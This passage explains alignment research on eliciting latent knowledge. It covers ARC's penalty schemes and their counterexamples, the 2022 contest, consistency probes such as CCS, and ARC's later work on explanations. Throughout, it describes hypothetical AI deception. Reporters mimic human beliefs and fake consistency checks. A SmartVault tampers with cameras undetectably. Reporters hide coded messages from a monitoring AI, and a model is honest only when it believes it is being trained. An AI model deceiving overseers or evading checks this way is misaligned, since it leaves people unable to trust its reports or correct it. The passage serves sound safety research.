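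Penalising time can also make a model less reliable. In Hubinger's example, a model learns to predict how spheres bounce inside a box, and in training most collisions happen between near neighbours. A fast program that checks only for those collisions fails once the spheres mix, while a simple program that uses one rule for every pair continues to work. More varied training data might prevent this failure.

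One way to avoid choosing λ₁ and λ₂ is to count the logic gates in the circuit that computes the answers. Each gate adds to both the computation and the length of the description, so the count combines time and size automatically. Hubinger had no strong reason to think that this balance would or wouldn't favour the translator.

### Variables that the predictor computes late

The penalties on size and time apply to the reporter itself. Another penalty depends on which of the predictor's variables the reporter uses. The forecast of the second part of the video is the last thing the predictor computes, and the simulator cannot answer without it. The translator can use variables that the predictor computed earlier, on the way to the forecast. (The probes of Mallen and colleagues likewise did better on middle layers.)

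Christiano and colleagues propose to let the reporter choose its variables and to penalise all the computation behind an answer:

penalty(R) = average over questions of (computation the predictor needs to produce the variables R uses + R's own computation)

Without the second term, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the later calculations itself without penalty. The sample code implements the penalty slightly differently, by giving the reporter the random numbers from which the predictor generates its internal state. The reporter then has to recompute any variable it needs, and late variables take longer.

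Suppose a robber steals the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips long after the robber has gone. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will ever reveal the theft, so the translator has the lower penalty on episodes like this.

The breaker replies with a reporter that goes through the predictor's variables in order and stops as soon as it can answer. If each further variable takes a lot of computation, it is worth using a lot of computation to find a reason to stop early. An honest reporter would answer "yes" only when it had a good argument that the diamond is in the room. A faster reporter also answers "yes" when it has a good argument that people will believe the diamond is there. In training, people's beliefs match the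 facts, so this looser rule is just as accurate, and the penalty favours it if it ever saves time.

The looser rule fails when a competent robber tampers with the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the predictor can compute that nobody will believe the diamond is stolen, but it has not yet computed whether the robber will steal it. The bad reporter stops there and answers that the diamond is safe. The SmartVault's search might select this kind of tampering because it is the only kind the reporter misses.

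ARC still found this failure encouraging because the bad reporter also looks for arguments about where the diamond really is, so it has to contain something like the translation. If developers knew the reporter's other rules in advance, they could train a translator to work alongside those rules and then remove the rules. ARC hoped that imitative generalization could find them, though it put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this plan at less than 50 per cent. Contest entrants suggested other ways to limit what the reporter reads, but ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that proposals letting the reporter choose its variables for each question met almost the same counterexample.

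### Reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which makes sense only if those nodes represent the right things. Many changes to the predictor would turn its answers into gibberish. The simulator uses only the nodes that represent the video, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a penalty of

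log(number of predictors that the reporter works with)

to a penalty on complexity or computation time. The logarithm has a natural interpretation. If N predictors work with a reporter, it takes about log₂ N bits to say which of them is the real one. A good translator reveals a lot about the predictor and leaves few bits to specify, so its parameters do "double duty": they define the reporter and also help to describe the predictor.

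Developers cannot count all possible predictors, so the algorithm estimates how hard it is to find one that works:

1. It starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for the smallest alternative with which the reporter's answers still look plausible to a person, given the videos the alternative forecasts.
2. It subtracts the alternative's score from the real predictor's score. (A score is the sum of squared parameters plus a charge for implausible answers.)
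3. It adds the reporter's own complexity.

The plausibility test has to be fairly strict. Otherwise the search may return a predictor that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen, because almost any reporter gives plausible answers about uneventful videos.

The counterexample is a simulator that checks which predictor it is given by comparing it with a stored copy of a particular predictor. If the two match, the simulator answers as a person would. Otherwise, it gives nonsense. It works with only one predictor, so no reporter could do better on the count. The check takes little time because a few random spot checks per question are enough, but storing the copy still takes extra parameters.

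The table uses invented numbers to show when this matters. "Size" means the sum of squared parameters, and the penalty is the reporter's size plus the amount by which the predictor's size exceeds that of the smallest predictor that works.

| Predictor's size | Reporter | Reporter's size | Smallest predictor that works | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Translator | 300 | 950 | 350 |
| 1,000 | Simulator | 100 | 200 | 900 |
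| 1,000 | Simulator with check | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 50 | Translator | 300 | 50 | 300 |
| 50 | Simulator | 100 | 10 | 140 |
| 50 | Simulator with check | 150 | 50 | 150 |

A penalty on size alone would select the plain simulator in both cases. The new penalty selects the translator when the predictor takes many parameters to describe, but not when it takes few. A predictor can have a short description and still have an enormous Bayes net if it reuses the same parameters many times. A low-level model of physics does this, because every atom obeys the same laws. The translator for such a predictor can be very large, while the stored copy takes few parameters to describe.

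The algorithm also has a loophole that does not require a simple predictor. A simulator could store only the number 1,000 and output nonsense whenever the predictor's size is below that. No smaller predictor would then work with it, so the simulator's penalty would be only about 100. The flaw is in the estimate rather than the original idea, because the simulator would still work with a vast number of predictors of size 1,000 or more.

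It remains unsettled whether the predictor in this counterexample is simple. A predictor that models the world as atoms needs to know the laws of physics and which starting arrangements of atoms are likely, including those that make up people. This covers everything it knows about human psychology, so its full description may be long. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully as the translator does. The translator therefore has to gain its advantage from the rest of the predictor, which may still be simple.

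Two contest entries extended the penalty to any reporter that developers could easily convert to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that training could produce a scrambled simulator that is too hard to convert. ARC still saw significant promise in the original penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which it thought was probably typical.

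## Consistency checks and the attempts that followed the report

A human simulator bases each answer on a single forecast video, so its answers may each be believable but inconsistent with one another. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a fifth penalty, for inconsistency across inputs.

In the simplest case, two plans involve almost the same actions and produce almost the same video, but only one video shows signs of tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that plan is probably a simulator. Developers can also look for odd patterns over many episodes by running the predictor on each one, asking the reporter the same questions and tallying its answers. People judge how plausible the resulting probabilities are, and training penalizes the reporter for implausible ones.

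Consistency checks might make lying consistently take more computation than answering honestly. If developers choose the inputs at random, a dishonest reporter cannot tell which other answers it has to agree with, and the number of possibilities is exponentially large. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory that a questioner can verify far more claims by questioning two witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one.

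### Strange correlations

In the report's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. The diamond looks safe at the end only if the SmartVault has defended it or has tampered with the camera, and each has a 1 per cent chance across all plans. Some plans have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and help to disable the camera. Given X, it assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering and a 1 per cent chance to a successful defence. People can notice X but do not see why it matters, so the human model still assigns each a 1 per cent chance.

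The direct translator reports the predictor's figures. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 49% × 1% = 0.49%.

The human simulator mixes the two models. It takes from the predictor the probability that the diamond will look safe, which is about 50 per cent. It then explains the safe-looking video as a person would, giving tampering and defence equal odds, so each gets 50% × 50% = 25%. A person would consider both at once an unlikely coincidence:

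P(both | looks safe) ≈ (1% × 1%) / 2% = 0.5%

P(both) ≈ 50% × 0.5% = 0.25%

The report gives 0.5 per cent for the last figure, apparently because it leaves out the 50 per cent factor it applies to the other two. The conclusion holds with either figure, because two independent events with a 25 per cent chance each would both occur about 6 per cent of the time.

| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if independent |
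|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |

The direction of the false correlation depends on the human model's error. Let s be the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe given X. The simulator assigns a probability of s/2 to tampering, s/2 to defence and 0.005s to both occurring, while independence would require s²/4 for both. The two joint probabilities are equal when s is 2 per cent, the human model's estimate. The simulator's answers imply a negative correlation between tampering and defence if s is higher, and a positive one if it is lower. Developers can estimate s from the reporter's answers and penalise whichever correlation a simulator would produce. The real events may not be independent, because the SmartVault might have the resources for only one of them. Even so, when X makes the diamond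 look safe more often than people expect, the simulator's negative correlation is always stronger than the translator's.

### How a reporter could fake consistency

The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that adjusts a simulator's answers to pass the checks:

1. It starts with the simulator's probabilities.
2. It looks for a property X of the current episode and two events, Y and Z, that a simulator would make suspiciously correlated given X.
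3. It shifts the probabilities of Y and Z the other way, without changing what they imply about the video.
4. It repeats this until the lower consistency penalty outweighs any extra error in its answers.

This reporter might even look more consistent than an honest one, because it can overcorrect. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether that would make the approach fail.

Most of these steps use only the human model, so they take little computation compared with translating a huge predictor. Finding out which way to shift the probabilities is the exception. In the example, the reporter has to determine whether X makes the diamond look safe more or less often than people expect. It could do this by running the full predictor on several other episodes that have property X, but that would be slow.

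A model of intermediate size would greatly reduce the computation required. Suppose the human net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human net, the human net is probably wrong, so the reporter can learn the direction of the error without the predictor. If computation is proportional to size, running the intermediate model a million times takes only two millionths of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

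Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories. They call this argument "very far from watertight", however, and think some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage in computation.

ARC also had three ideas for which it knew no clear counterexample. One combines the penalties with imitative generalization, so that people can tell honest translation apart from the other strategies a reporter might learn. Another uses consistency to compress the reporter. Developers specify a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and an algorithm searches for a definition that fits, though the facts must also rule out the simulator. ARC was most excited about the third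 idea, examining the reasons for consistency, but did not yet know how to define a "reason". A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's variables are, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story.

### The 2022 contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new strategies, with prizes of up to $50,000. An entry could win without solving the problem if it required a new counterexample. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

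Each entry had to work even in a world that combined all the difficulties found so far. The translator may be arbitrarily large and slow, while a small, fast simulator matches it on every question a person can think of. The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true, and its huge net may have a shorter description than the human net. The list also includes two difficulties about tampering:

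- Some tampering looks entirely innocent, and no later action can reveal it.
- Undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering, even in its early steps.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers proposals to catch tampering with more sensors or experiments. A simulator defeats hidden cameras by predicting their readings too. The post also considers looking for plans that resemble visible tampering. In its extreme counterexample, an AI commits to a digital fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Changing one action then triggers the device, which prevents the tampering instead of exposing it.

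### A reporter that is useful to a second AI

A simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

Sixteen people or teams won prizes for a stronger version, in which the answers must also be useful to a second AI. Typically, the second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter earns a reward when the guesses are good. The second AI has limited computing power, so it may be unable to decode randomly chosen stories, but it could easily use an honest description.

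The reporter can get round this by hiding messages in its answers. It might vary its wording, or agree on a code in which "yes" and "no" stand for something else whenever people don't know the right answer. The code can carry more information than the truth. If the true answer to a question is "yes" 99 per cent of the time, an honest answer conveys on average only

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

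while a code that uses both answers equally often conveys a full bit. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the code carries 100 bits and the truth about 8. ARC thought such codes were almost always possible, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that they defeated.

The prizewinning entries made it harder for the reporter to hide messages in its answers, for example by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that describes a complete and consistent world but chooses its details to encode a message. For example, it could make up events on the dark side of the moon, which have no bearing on anything else. Developers could leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but when tampering is plausible, the video leaves many relevant details open. These include whether any tampering took place, so the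 reporter could use that answer to encode its message too. ARC acknowledged that finding a suitable world might take too much computation. It awarded these entries prizes because it considered the feasibility of that search a substantial extra assumption.

### A sequence of reporters

Another group of entrants proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors, M₁ to Mₙ, each with its own reporter, R₁ to Rₙ. The penalty applies to the difference between consecutive reporters, not to each reporter's total complexity. With a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. After that, each small change in the predictor should require only a small change in the translator, whereas switching to human simulation would always add a fixed amount of complexity. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that if a model is honest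 early in training, small updates will keep it honest.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that learns a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might start by tracking gliders and then learn to track individual cells. Its predictions can still change gradually, because it can average the forecasts from both methods and slowly give more weight to the new one. But the reporter needs a completely new translator as soon as the new method has any weight.

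Suppose, using invented numbers, that each ordinary update to the translator adds 5 units of complexity, a simulator adds 100, and a translator for the new method adds 300. Honest translation adds the least complexity until the new method appears, when a simulator adds less. The resulting reporter may translate knowledge stored in the old form and simulate a human for the rest. A builder could reply that the predictor might learn to convert between cells and gliders. ARC thought it easy to imagine a case where the predictor improves more by refining the new method than by learning to convert.

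Two other prizewinning ideas had different counterexamples. One penalised a reporter if its answers changed sharply when the predictor's state changed slightly, but inserting the word "not" into a stored sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning. The other edited the predictor's state to change one answer and checked whether the remaining answers were still plausible, but a reporter can detect the edit and use it as a signal for which set of answers to give.

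### Consistency tests on language models

Other researchers have used consistency to look for knowledge in real models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". The probe reads the model's activations and gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

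[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, which would also meet that condition.

CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. The loss does not determine which of the two groups of answers is "yes", so the researchers used whichever assignment was more accurate. For one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of its own answers by 9.5 percentage points but did not lower the accuracy of CCS.

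A human simulator would pass this test too, since a person who believes the diamond is safe also rejects the statement that it is not. According to Canavan and colleagues, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed a similar failure, in which CCS sorted statements by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them. The paper also cites a calculation that a simpler method is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS, which suggests that the consistency term may contribute little.

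A newer method checks consistency across a whole dataset, as ARC's penalty does. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = α × predictability(D) − contradictions(D)

Predictability is high when the model can infer each label from all the others. The second term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both labelled "true", and α sets the balance. The method reached 80 per cent accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, the same as with correct labels, while people reached 60 per cent. It did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model did not connect that preference with quality. The method can therefore elicit concepts already prominent in the model, but "the diamond's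 location" might not be one of them under a severe ontology mismatch.

Unsupervised methods also struggle when the events they must detect are rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether such methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99 or 100 per cent safe. None scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on separate, easy, labelled questions reached 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of unsupervised methods may go unnoticed, since developers need these methods most when they have no correct labels to check them against.

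### ARC's turn to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself pursued the idea of examining reasons. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, released later in 2022, is about an open problem that ARC considered central to its approach to ELK. The problem is how to estimate a quantity by reasoning about what produces it, presuming that things are independent until an argument shows otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². This suggests, but does not prove, that there are infinitely many such pairs.

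ARC hoped to explain neural networks in a similar way and use the explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for inputs where a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. In the SmartVault, the forecast normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there. A detector would flag a plan if the forecast showed the diamond because of a false camera feed, and it would not have to translate the predictor's variables to do this. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC staff member, reports that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

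ARC now concentrates on estimating how a network behaves without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The account illustrates this with a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone wants the function's average up to 2³⁰ and has checked 1,000 values, which add up to 40. Sampling gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats the untested values as cancelling out, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Similarly, a model that behaves well on every input its developers try may behave differently on others.

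ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some mechanistic estimate does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrated a substantial improvement over sampling for untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. ELK concerns trained networks, and the estimator would also have to take their structure into account. By its own account, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind. Because the workings of a finished network could be obscured, as they were in the contest's scrambled simulators, ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training.

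*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another difficulty. An explanation of limited size would have to cover a model's hidden scheming, which contributes nothing to its performance, without also covering countless other irrelevant details. In a 2026 comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the organization had much clearer answers to most of the essay's questions than in 2025, but did not know whether critics would find those answers more comforting.

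In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who became the organisation's executive director again in 2026, writes that if researchers understood why a model's answers are good in training, they could predict when the answers will get worse, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. ARC's plan depends on two assumptions: that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network to do it. Christiano considers the first very likely and the second less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 per cent, and thinks that if the plan fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.
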